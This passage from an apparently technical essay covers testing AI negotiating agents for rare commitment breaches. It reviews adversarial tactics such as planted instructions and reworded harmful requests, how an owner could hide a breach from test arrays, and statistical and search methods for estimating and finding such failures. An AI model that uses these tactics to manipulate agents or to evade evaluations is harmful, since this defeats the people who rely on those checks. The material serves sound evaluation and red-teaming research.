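| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.6 | 10.2 | 36.9 | 52.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The untrained Qwen model broke its limit three and a half times as often with the unyielding seller as with the ordinary one. It broke the limit nearly as often, 32.4% of the time, when GPT-5.4 played the seller with ordinary instructions. None of these sellers knew the budget, and each persona was a single paragraph that wasn't written for a particular buyer. If B had studied the policy, B might get it to break its limit much more often.

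Training that penalised every offer above the budget sharply reduced the breaches. The trained buyer still exceeded its budget about twelve times as often with the unyielding seller as with the ordinary one, although that figure rests on only six breaches in 512 negotiations. GPT-5.4 never exceeded its budget in these tests, but with only 128 products, zero breaches with one kind of seller can only rule out a breach rate above about 2% with that kind of seller.

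The most effective tactic also varies from model to model. In Liu's *Faithful Delegates?*, planted instructions worked best on average, but not for 9 of the 17 models. An average over models would hide this variation, but a B with a copy of the policy could find out which tactic works on that policy. Earlier parts of a conversation also affected later agreements. In some of Liu's negotiations, the client tightened the limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements reached afterward met the old limit but not the new one.

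B also controls the opening offer. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents, each with randomly drawn priorities, negotiate a ten-term contract for the sale of a car. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price that either side proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. The opening prices weren't assigned at random, so some of this link may have another cause. But if A's policy has the same tendency, B could open at 10 to make 30 look generous, and a tester who always starts with the offer of 30 would never see the effect.

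Some models accept deals that are worse for them than no deal, even when nobody is trying to trick them. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models negotiated supply contracts with each other 9,840 times. Although the prompts included the payoff formulas, the least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and 0.0% for the most capable.

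Results from one setting may not carry over to another, so the problem may persist as models improve, despite the last figure. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept loss-making offers in simple bargaining over a single item, although it knew its own cost or value. In one case, a safeguard outside the model blocked the trade.

### When the average is good enough

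So far, B has been an adversary who looks for weaknesses and exploits them, but many real counterparties do neither. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five language models bargain over groceries such as rice and soap. In some trials, one side knew both sides' price limits and the other knew only its own. Economic theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the gains from trade, but it took less than half with each of the five models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles and only the seller was informed, the buyer took 70%. The uninformed agents tended to open with bold offers, while the informed ones opened less aggressively and conceded more.

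Cosentino and colleagues similarly found that when they told only the seller what the buyer cared about, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. In *Faithful Delegates?*, the scripted counterparty holds out for the client's exact limit once the agent reveals it. Liu describes this counterparty as harsher than today's language models, so tests against it may overstate the danger from a typical partner.

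However, this weakness seems to come from how developers have trained these models, and further training can remove it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model to maximise its profit, and it became a stronger but less honest bargainer. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, about 31,000 practice negotiations, which is not many for software, raised the Qwen buyer's share of the available gains from 24% to 84% in the deals it closed. If B has a copy of A's policy, B could practise against it, so A should not count on B being a poor bargainer when the stakes are high.

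The average is the right measure when the people who choose the situations know nothing about the policy's weak points and the tests resemble the offers they make. A shop whose agent haggles with thousands of customers may be in this position. The two sides could also agree that B names only the number and a neutral program draws the wording, timing and history from the test distribution, which would make Q the same as P and M equal to 1.

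Small departures from the test distribution cause limited error in the estimated risk. Srivastava notes that if the testers' distribution differs from real use by at most τ in total variation distance, the error is at most τL. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of situations. For A's floor, the breach rate in real use is therefore at most p + τ. Unlike the bound with M, this one still works when some real situations never appear in the tests.

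Suppose 1% of A's counterparties know a wording that always gets 30 accepted, and the other 99% behave like the testers' distribution. The breach rate is then at most p + 1%. Each breach costs A 10 units compared with a deal at 40, so the average loss is about 0.1 units per deal. A business that makes thousands of small deals could treat that as a running cost. If A makes only one large deal, with someone who knows the wording, it loses the full 10 units. The 1% may also grow, because a wording that works is easy to copy.

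## How much of the range of possible situations can tests cover?

If B can choose any situation, one precaution is to test some situations of every kind. Then, even if B knows the policy well, B can't find a kind that the testers skipped. The amount of testing this takes depends on what counts as a kind.

### Seeing every kind at least once

Suppose the testers sort low offers into K kinds, for example by topic, tone and language, and each random draw is equally likely to be of any kind. When i kinds are still missing, a draw produces one of them with probability i/K, so the next new kind takes K/i draws on average. The average number of draws needed to see all K kinds is therefore

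K(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) ≈ K(ln K + 0.58)

This is known as the coupon collector's problem. If there are K = 1,000 equally likely kinds, seeing all of them takes about 7,500 draws on average, including 1,000 to find the last one. A 95% chance of seeing every kind takes about 9,900 draws. If the kinds are not equally likely, the number of draws needed depends mostly on the rarest ones. A kind that makes up a millionth of the distribution takes a million draws on average to appear.

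Testers who can write offers of any given kind don't have to wait for them to turn up, so they can test each kind equally often. Suppose they draw 32 offers at random within each of the 1,000 kinds and see no breach in any of the 32,000 tests. They can then say with 95% confidence that no kind has a breach rate above 9.1%, the earlier threshold for an offer of 30 when B can return at a delay cost of 1. The large number of kinds doesn't weaken this conclusion, because if even one kind had a higher rate, the chance of seeing no breach in its 32 tests would be less than 5%.

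B now gains nothing by picking the kind, as long as chance picks the offer within it. But if B also picks the offer, the testers have the same problem on a smaller scale, because they know only the average for each kind. Narrower kinds reduce what B can gain by picking the offer, but they increase K.

### Estimating what the tests have missed

Testers often can't list the kinds of situation in advance, but they can estimate how much they have missed by counting the kinds they have seen exactly once. If f₁ kinds have appeared exactly once in n draws, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next draw will be of a new kind is f₁/n. This works because a draw picked at random from the n has probability f₁/n of being the only one of its kind, and the next draw has almost the same chance of differing in kind from all the earlier ones. If 50 kinds have appeared exactly once in 10,000 draws,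 the chance is about 0.5%, so testers can expect a new kind within about 200 more draws.

Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and ecologists use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied it to fuzzers, which are programs that search for bugs by feeding software large numbers of generated inputs. Each input corresponds to a captured animal, and the path the input takes through the code might be its species. If no input has triggered a bug so far, one that would trigger a bug counts as an undiscovered species. The chance that the next input belongs to a new species is therefore an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a bug. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months and found the estimates reasonably accurate.

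The Good-Turing estimate of 0.5% is a much weaker limit on A's breach rate than the 0.03% that the rule of three gives after 10,000 clean tests. It is more useful for showing how much of the test distribution consists of kinds of situation that the testers have never seen. The policy could breach every time in some of those kinds, and B could seek them out. The estimate also doesn't show how many unseen kinds there are. The missing 0.5% could be 50 kinds with a probability of one in 10,000 each, or 5 million kinds at one in a billion each.

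The count can mislead if one test covers several new things. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) distinguishes the chance that the next test covers any new code from the average number of new pieces of code it covers, which is higher. Suppose the testers count features of offers instead of whole kinds, and 50 features have appeared only once. If those 50 came from ten odd offers with five features each, the chance that the next offer contains something new is nearer 0.1% than 0.5%.

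Böhme also points out that such estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate, and compares the fuzzer to a net that misses any animal smaller than its mesh. If A's testers never forge a message from A's owner, their estimate does not cover forged messages, however many tests they run.

The method also assumes that the chance of drawing each kind stays the same. Many fuzzers violate this assumption by design, because they keep inputs that reached new code and try variations on them. A's testers might similarly rework offers that the policy almost accepted. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, note that the chance of finding a given error then rises as the search goes on, so including the early, less effective tests can make the remaining risk look too small. They propose new estimators to correct for this. Böhme had argued in 2018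 that the bias fades as discoveries slow down, but Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues still describe it as an obstacle to estimating how much code a fuzzer can reach. A's testers can avoid the problem by basing the estimate only on a separate random sample of tests.

### Grids and the cost of dimension

Some features of a situation vary continuously, such as how long B waits before answering. If the policy's behaviour can't change too quickly between neighbouring situations, a finite grid of tests can cover all of them. Suppose d features each run from 0 to 1, and b(s) changes by at most L times the largest change in any one feature. A test at the centre of a cell of width w then gives b(s) for the whole cell to within Lw/2. To get within ε everywhere, the testers need about

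(L/2ε)ᵈ

tests. With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, they need ten cells per dimension. If b(s) is at most 4% at every tested point, it is at most 9% everywhere, which is just low enough to deter B. Unlike the guarantees from random tests, this one holds for any situation B picks.

But the number of tests needed rises steeply with the number of features. Two features take 100 tests, and ten take 10 billion, which would cost $100 million at one cent each. If L is 10 instead of 1, ten features take 10²⁰ tests. Placing the tests more cleverly does not help in the worst case, because each test covers only a small cube around itself and the cubes must fill the whole space.

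Tests alone can't establish the value of L, because the policy could jump to certain acceptance and back between two tested situations. The steepest change in b(s) between tested situations is therefore only a lower limit on L. Someone with access to the weights can calculate an upper limit by multiplying together the most that each layer of the network can magnify a difference between two inputs. This limit is valid but often too high to be useful. If each of 50 layers can double a difference, it is about 10¹⁵. The owner could lower it by building the network so that no layer magnifies differences much.

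The size of the offer needs separate treatment, because a policy with a firm floor must switch suddenly from rejecting offers to accepting them. If the chance of acceptance could rise by only one percentage point for each extra unit offered, a policy that never accepted less than 40 would accept an offer of 60 at most 20% of the time. The method doesn't suit changes in wording well either, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

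### Covering combinations of features

Many features of an offer are simply present or absent. B may set a deadline or not, and may open with an even lower offer or not. Twenty such features can be combined in 1,048,576 ways. Software testers reduce the number with covering arrays, in which each row is a test and each column is a feature. In a t-way covering array, every possible setting of any t features appears together in at least one row. NIST, the US standards agency, gives an array of five tests that covers all pairs among four features. For an offer of 30, it might look like this:

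| Test | Deadline | Opening offer of 10 | Cites a legal cap | Draft contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |

*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives the exact minimum number of tests needed to cover all four combinations of yes and no for every pair of yes/no features. It is the smallest n for which C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) is at least the number of features, where ⌈n/2⌉ is n/2 rounded up. Twenty features take 8 tests, and 12 tests are enough for as many as 462 features. For combinations of three or more features, the minimum also grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of features.

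Testers need 18 tests to cover every combination of values for any three of 20 two-valued features. An array of 18 tests that does this had been known for decades, and Hiess and Kampel (2025), in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, proved that no smaller one exists, using a computation that ran for almost 512 days. The 18 tests cover 9,120 different settings of three features. Testers without the array could toss a coin for every feature in each test, and would then need about 91 tests for a 95% chance of covering the same settings. For combinations of six features, coin tossing takes about 1,130 tests for the same chance of full coverage.

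If some setting of at most t features always causes a breach, whatever the other features are, a t-way array is certain to reveal it. This holds even though B can choose any of the million combinations. If the setting causes a breach only some of the time, the testers need to repeat each test. Running each of the 18 tests 32 times, or 576 runs in total, would give them a 95% chance of detecting any given combination of three features that raises b(s) above 9.1% whatever the other features are.

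The guarantee covers only the listed features, and treats all deadlines, for example, as equivalent. It also fails if a breach depends on more than t features. An owner who wanted to hide a breach from a three-way array could make it depend on four features, or on all 20. 18 tests would have less than a 0.002% chance of finding a breach that depended on all 20.

### How many features does a breach need?

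Most known faults in ordinary software need only a few conditions to trigger them. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software. None of the failures needed more than six conditions at once. In 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyse, testing every pair of settings could have found 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures. Testing pairs was less effective for the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, revealing over 80% of some types of bug but only about half of others.

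NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* adds that in several studies, tests of all combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing had found, but it warns that the method can't guarantee finding every defect. Error reports are also likely to miss complex faults, because a fault that needs 15 conditions at once would rarely occur in normal use. Kuhn and colleagues also caution that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. A negotiation is such a sequence, and B controls much of it.

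There is less reason to expect simple triggers in a neural network. A programmer usually writes rules that check a few conditions at a time, whereas a network adds up many small influences. Suppose each of 20 persuasive features pushes A's policy slightly towards accepting 30, and the policy accepts it when at least 18 are present. Only 211 of the million combinations cause a breach, and an array of 18 tests, with the yes and no settings swapped at random in each column, has at most a 0.4% chance of including one. B could still find the weakness by using all 20 features at once. The testers should therefore add that combination to the array, but they can do so only if they know which way each feature pushes.

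Some breaches have simple triggers. In Liu's negotiations, a single planted instruction raised the average rate of breaches. By contrast, the altered pictures that fool image classifiers often combine tiny changes to thousands of pixels. With relatively few tests, a covering array can therefore find breaches of A's policy that have simple triggers, but finding none does not rule out breaches with more complex triggers.

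### Neuron coverage

All these methods need a list of kinds or features, which the testers may get wrong. Testers with access to the weights might instead try to measure coverage inside the network. Programmers commonly check what share of a program's lines their tests have run, since a test can't reveal a fault in a line it never reaches. That check is little use for a network, which runs much the same code whatever the input. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. On three networks that read handwritten digits, the standard set of 10,000 test images reached only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons, so even a large test set can leave many neurons inactive.

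Later researchers proposed finer measures. As *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains, one divides the range of outputs each neuron produced in training into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts the neurons whose outputs go outside that range during the tests. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes measures that check pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers, for example whether a change in the sign of one neuron's output changes the sign of the other's.

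There is only poor evidence that networks fail less often when tests cover more of their neurons, so high coverage isn't very reassuring. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that coverage had a limited correlation with robustness. The link can be weak because a breach may depend on a combination of neurons. Suppose one neuron in A's policy responds to deadlines and another to legal caps, and the policy breaches its commitment by accepting 30 only when both are active. Testing one offer with only a deadline and another with only a legal cap would cover both neurons but miss the breach. Testing every pair of neurons together would catch it, but other breaches may depend on hundreds of neurons, and it is harder to word an offer so that it activates a particular set of neurons than to add a deadline.

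Neuron coverage also doesn't account for what the policy has to do in the tests. Testers could activate every neuron with varied offers of 60 and never learn whether the policy accepts 30. The measures may still help testers decide where to look next. If an offer of 30 pushes many neurons outside their usual range, it is at least unlike what the policy was trained on, and testers could try variations on it before running more tests with familiar offers.

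## Can very rare breaches be measured without waiting for them?

If A's policy breaches in one random test out of a million, 10 million tests will show only about ten breaches. Nearly every run ends in the rejection that the testers expected. They can learn more from the same number of runs by testing mainly where breaches are likely, then correcting the result for that choice of tests.

### Weighting the tests

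This method is called importance sampling. The testers draw situations from a distribution Q of their own choosing instead of the test distribution P. Since

p = Σ P(s) b(s) = Σ Q(s) × [P(s)/Q(s)] × b(s)

they can estimate the breach rate from n tests as

(1/n) Σ wᵢcᵢ, with wᵢ = P(sᵢ)/Q(sᵢ)

where cᵢ is 1 if test i shows a breach and 0 otherwise. If the testers make a situation 5,000 times as likely as it was, each breach in it counts for 1/5,000. The estimate is right on average as long as Q gives some probability to every situation in the test distribution where the policy can breach.

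Suppose one in 10,000 offers in the test distribution contains a forged message from A's owner. The policy accepts 30 in 1% of those cases and never otherwise, so p is one in a million. If the testers put forged messages in half of 10,000 offers, they will see about 50 breaches, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is then 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million, with a typical error of 14%. Random tests would need 50 million runs to be as accurate.

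The testers in this example already knew where to look. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) showed how a predictor can learn where to look. The researchers trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. From random starting postures, the final agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely for a predictor to learn from, but weaker versions from earlier in training had fallen much more often. The researchers used those falls to train a network to predict the risk of a fall from the starting posture. When they tried the postures it rated most dangerous, they needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall.

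Measuring the failure rate took more runs than finding one failure, because the sample had to include all the ways of falling. The researchers needed 15,000 episodes with the predictor, and 510,000 without it, to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. They also proved that the best Q draws each situation in proportion to P(s)√b(s), so a wording that always gets 30 accepted should get only ten times the boost of one that works 1% of the time.

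The approach relies on weaker versions failing in much the same way as the final one. A's owner could disclose earlier versions of the policy along with the current one, but the earlier versions would not reveal a weakness that the owner added in the last week of training.

### Reaching a rare breach in stages

Multilevel splitting, which dates from work on particle physics around 1951, breaks one very unlikely event into several fairly likely ones. It needs a score g(s) that shows how close the policy is to a breach. For A's policy, the score could be the probability of accepting an offer of 30, and the final level could be the earlier threshold of 9.1%. With levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, and L₀ low enough that every situation passes it,

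Pr(g ≥ L_K) = Π (from k = 1 to K) Pr(g ≥ L_k | g ≥ L_{k−1})

If a tenth of the situations that pass each level also pass the next, the probability of passing nine levels is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion.

The testers might start with 10,000 random offers and set the first level at the score that the top 1,000 reach. They replace the other 9,000 with copies of those 1,000 and make many small random changes to every offer. They undo any change that takes an offer below the level, and accept the rest at rates that preserve the proportions of the test distribution. This produces 10,000 varied offers above the first level, which they use to set the second. If the offers at each stage were independent, the typical error after nine stages would be about 9%.

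Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal proofs had already shown that 172 of 500 properties could be violated by some input and the rest could not. Ten billion random samples found no violation for eight of the 172. Splitting found violations for all 172, and typically took three seconds per property instead of three minutes.

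Splitting works best when the score rises gradually on the way to a breach. If one exact phrase turns certain rejection into certain acceptance, and similar phrases have no effect, the stages do not lead to that phrase. Small changes are also harder to define for text than for the speeds and positions of cars. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) nevertheless applies such nested levels to prompts, using only query access.

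### Rare actions in a single situation

A language model picks its words at random, so a breach can also be rare within one situation. This matters when B loses little by repeating an offer. If B loses only 0.001 units by returning, it gains from offering 30 whenever b(s) exceeds about one in 10,000. Ruling out a rate that high by direct testing would take about 30,000 runs without a breach for every wording.

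*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to refuse harmful requests still occasionally comply with many of them. The researchers gave five models 313 such requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next word, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For the most cautious model, Olmo 3 7B, the corresponding figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

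One method needs fewer answers because it samples from a deliberately less safe version of each model. While the model is writing, the method adds a multiple of the average difference between its internal activations on safe and unsafe examples. It then weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates matched those from sampling the original model directly, with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to measure probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights and a second model to judge which answers are harmful.

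In the same experiments, the researchers had another model reword each request 25 times, with no attempt to trick the model being tested. For one request, the most effective rewrite raised the probability that the model Phi-4 would comply from about one in a million to 19%. A low b(s) for one wording of an offer of 30 is therefore poor evidence about b(s) for another wording.

Longer answers make the weights unstable, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 100 tokens, the weight is nearly 14,000, and a single answer can dominate the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training a copy of the model to produce the rare event while penalising it for moving too far from the original. The paper tests events as rare as one in a billion on models with 120 million and 2.6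 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. When the event was a chosen token appearing with a probability below one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even with training included. The estimates were still rough. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of 16 of the true probability.

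A tester who has a less safe version of the policy can also use it to estimate the breach rate by extrapolation. The tester blends the two models' predictions in different proportions and measures how often each blend breaches. Suppose the rate is 10% when the policy has 50% of the weight, 1% when it has 60% and 0.1% when it has 70%. If that trend continues, the policy on its own breaches about once in a million runs. But the less safe version might accept 30 mainly under deadlines, while the policy does so mainly when B cites a legal cap. The trend would then describe only the deadline breaches, and the estimate could be far too low.

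*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies physicists' methods for sampling rare events to a small model trained on children's stories. The researchers looked for stories in unusually difficult language. They repeatedly cut a story at a random point, had the model write a new ending, and were more likely to keep the new version if it was harder to read. They did this with several strengths of preference, then combined all the stories, weighting them to cancel out the preference. With the same amount of generated text as about 4 million ordinary stories, they could estimate probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could. Some of the lowest estimates changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the length of the runs, so only the order of magnitude is reliable there.

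This method also needs a score that changes smoothly. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their own events, it found no examples of any rarer than about one in 100,000. They attribute this to the method's small edits, which rarely lead from one isolated group of answers to another. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) adapts another method from physics, which requires no training and does not change how the model generates text.

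### Forecasting the worst of many wordings

B cares less about the average wording than about the best one it can find. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the highest breach probability among a large number of queries from a much smaller sample. They measure the probability for each query in the sample, and then fit a curve to the ten highest. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for large n the highest probability among n queries roughly follows

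−ln b_max(n) ≈ k n^(−β)

where the fit determines k and β. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then shrinks −ln b_max by the same factor.

Suppose A's testers measure b(s) for 1,000 random wordings of the offer of 30. They find that the highest value is typically one in a million among 100 wordings and one in 10,000 among 1,000. Between these two points −ln b_max falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it continues to fall by a third with each tenfold increase, the forecast is:

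| Wordings drawn at random | Highest b(s) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 10 million | 16% |

B would pass the 9.1% threshold after drawing about 2 million wordings, although none of the 1,000 the testers tried came close.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecast of the highest probability was too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, were too low 72% of the time.

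These forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the sample, and the researchers did not study adversaries who adapt to the model. If B improves on the best wording so far, B may pass 9.1% much sooner than the table suggests. A planted trigger would not fit the curve, because the probabilities for ordinary wordings contain no sign of it.

### Estimating from the weights

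Importance sampling and splitting give a rate above zero only if the testers produce a breach. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that producing one shouldn't always be necessary. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that leads to a given output, but treating the bits as random makes it easy to estimate that output's probability, one in 2²⁵⁶.

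One way to estimate the probability of a rare output is to extrapolate from a network's internal activations. The method records the activations just before the output for many random inputs, and splits each record into a component that pushes towards the rare output and a remainder. It then combines every component with every remainder, as though the two were independent, and counts how many combinations would produce the rare output. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial records.

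"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested several estimation methods on small language models with one to four layers. Each method estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice on random inputs, where the true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Extrapolation was more accurate than random sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate than both.

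That ranking depends partly on how the errors are scored. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) notes that importance sampling often finds no example of the rarest tokens and reports zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester would not have. Parulekar and Liu also found that the extrapolation method tends to overestimate rare events, because the two parts of each record are not really independent. Their own method, which applies splitting to the activations, was less biased. Someone who relies on A's floor may still prefer the overestimate, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a floor that fails.

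Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where Wu and Hilton did their work, have since shown that estimates can be made without any samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple networks in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next. The researchers start from a formula for the distribution of inputs and calculate how each layer transforms it, tracking the averages of the activations, how pairs of them vary together, and higher-order statistics of the same type.

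For a network of fixed depth with n neurons per layer, random sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. The new method takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough, so its advantage grows in proportion to the width. The researchers also tested it on rare events in networks with 256 neurons per layer. Using about as much computation as 5,700 random samples, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million to within 30%. That many random samples would almost always include no such event.

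However, both the proof and these tests concern networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs, whereas a bargaining policy is a trained network that reads text. Wu and colleagues leave trained networks, and networks whose weights an adversary has chosen, as open problems. They think both probably require access to a record of how the weights were trained or chosen. A's owner might therefore have to disclose the training history as well as the weights, and the other side would need some way to check that the history was genuine.

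### When the sampler misses a kind of breach

Importance sampling is right on average, but a given set of tests can still miss a cause of breaches. Suppose that, besides the 1% of forged messages that work, A's policy accepts 30 whenever an offer mixes two particular languages. One in 100,000 offers in the test distribution mixes them, which raises the true breach rate from one to eleven in a million. The testers don't suspect this, and their Q produces such an offer only once in 10 million tests.

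Testers who run 10,000 tests have a 99.9% chance of never drawing a mixed-language offer, in which case they report a rate of about one in a million, with an error of 14%. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, they see a breach with a weight of 100 and report a rate of about 1%. The average of all these reports is exactly the true rate, eleven in a million. But testers who run the procedure once will almost certainly report a figure eleven times too low, and they won't be able to tell from the spread of their results.

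Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates will often be too low if the predictor underrates some failures. They checked their humanoid results against 20 million random episodes. Testers who need a special method usually can't make that check, because the breach is too rare for random tests to find.

The testers can keep every weight at or below 2 by drawing half of their situations from the original test distribution. If none of the 5,000 tests drawn this way shows a breach, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 0.06% on the breach rate, which is still 600 times their estimate of one in a million. Importance sampling can very precisely measure the rate of breaches that testers know how to produce, but without further assumptions it can't lower the limit on breaches they don't know how to produce much below what random tests would give.

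Scoring errors can push the estimate in the opposite direction. If a scorer mistakes one rejection in 10,000 for an acceptance, a policy that never breaches will appear to breach once in 10,000 cases. Testers measuring rates of one in a million therefore need to check every apparent breach, which is feasible when there are only a few dozen.

### How far a low probability protects

Like any breach rate, these estimates apply only to the testers' distribution, but Wu and Hilton argue that a low enough breach probability also protects against a change of distribution. They suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the policy could meet in use, then estimating how often the policy would do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. This works because, as explained earlier, b(s) can't exceed p/P(s).

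If B can choose among a billion equally likely wordings, p must be below about nine in 100 billion to keep b(s) below 9.1% for all of them. Random tests would need 33 billion clean runs to show that, so a reliable way to measure such low probabilities with fewer runs would be a real advance. The owner would also have to eliminate ordinary mistakes, because even one accidental acceptance per million offers would put p far above the limit.

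Real messages allow many more possibilities. If an offer has 50 places with ten possible words in each, there are 10⁵⁰ versions, and p has to be below about 10⁻⁵¹. Splitting can produce estimates that small. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues treated a probability as zero only once it fell below about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. But a result of zero means only that the procedure found no path to a violation. They also caution that their method may not suit cases with an effective adversary, and B needs only one version that works.

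An estimate calculated from the weights would not depend on finding that version, so this is the most promising way to make Wu and Hilton's reply work for messages of realistic length. Existing methods are far from able to do this. In the Alignment Research Center's tests on untrained networks, their advantage over simpler methods disappeared at probabilities of around two in 100 million.

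## What does a directed search for a breach show when it fails?

A claims to reject every offer below 40 in every situation B can create, so a single acceptance of 30 refutes the claim. Anyone who doubts the result can run the same offer on the same policy, so it doesn't matter how the testers found the offer. If the policy is randomized, five acceptances in 20 fresh runs of the offer show with 95% confidence that b(s) exceeds the earlier threshold of 9.1%.

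A search that finds nothing shows only that this search, with its starting points and its budget, did not reach a breach. The value of that result depends on d, the chance that the search would have found a breach if one existed. Suppose a tester starts with even odds that the policy has a breach B could use. After a failed search, the probability falls to

(1 − d)/(2 − d)

Suppose the probability that a breach exists is 50% before the search, and d is the chance that the search would find an existing breach. If d is 95%, a failed search lowers that probability to 4.8%. If d is 10%, it lowers it only to 47%. A failed search doesn't put an upper bound on the breach rate p, because the search did not draw its situations from the test distribution. Testers need random tests or importance sampling to estimate p.

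### Four ways to search

Most searches again use a score, such as the probability that A's policy accepts 30. The table describes four common methods.

| Search | Starts with | Repeated step | Stops when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked random candidates | A generator of offers | Draw an offer, score it and keep it if it is among the 100 best so far | The budget runs out; the testers then rerun the 100 best |
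| Evolutionary search | A few hundred varied offers | Drop the offers with the lowest scores and replace them with altered or combined copies of the others | An offer passes the threshold, or the best score stops rising |
| Gradient search | One offer and the policy's weights | Calculate how a small change in each input number affects the score, then move all the numbers in the direction that raises it | The offer passes the threshold, or no small change raises the score |
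| Trained opponent | A frozen copy of the policy and a second network that plays B | Play a batch of negotiations, then adjust only the second network, towards the moves that earned it most | The opponent succeeds often enough, or the budget runs out |

Testers can also rank candidates at each turn of a conversation. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) does this with models that generate moves in a board game. One of its attackers plays whichever legal move is most likely to make the model reply with an illegal one. For comparison, another attacker moves at random. A's testers need the same comparison, because a search that does no better than random choice adds nothing to random tests.

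Evolutionary search resembles the splitting method described earlier, except that it does not preserve the proportions of the test distribution. It can therefore concentrate on promising offers, but it gives no estimate of p. Its candidates can also end up being variations on one idea. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a quality-diversity search, which avoids this by keeping the best candidate of each kind. For A's policy, such a search might keep the best offer with a deadline, the best with a draft contract and so on.

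Gradient search requires weight access, but each step takes only about as much compute as a few runs and shows how every input number affects the score. A tester with only query access would need about a thousand extra runs to estimate the effects of a thousand numbers. The method suits quantities such as B's delay before answering better than it suits wording, because no word lies a tenth of the way from "final" to "flexible". For wording, the testers have to round each result to real words and run the policy again.

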